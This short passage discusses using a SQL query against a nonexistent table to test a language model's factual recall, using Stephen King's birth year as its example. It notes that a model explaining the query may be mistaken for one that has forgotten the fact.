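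SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is a more unusual format for a question because the table being queried doesn't exist. To answer `SELECT birth_year FROM authors WHERE name = 'Stephen King'` with 1947, the model has to respond as if it were the database and supply the year from memory. It might reasonably explain the query instead, and a tester who notices only that the year is missing could mistake that for forgetting.
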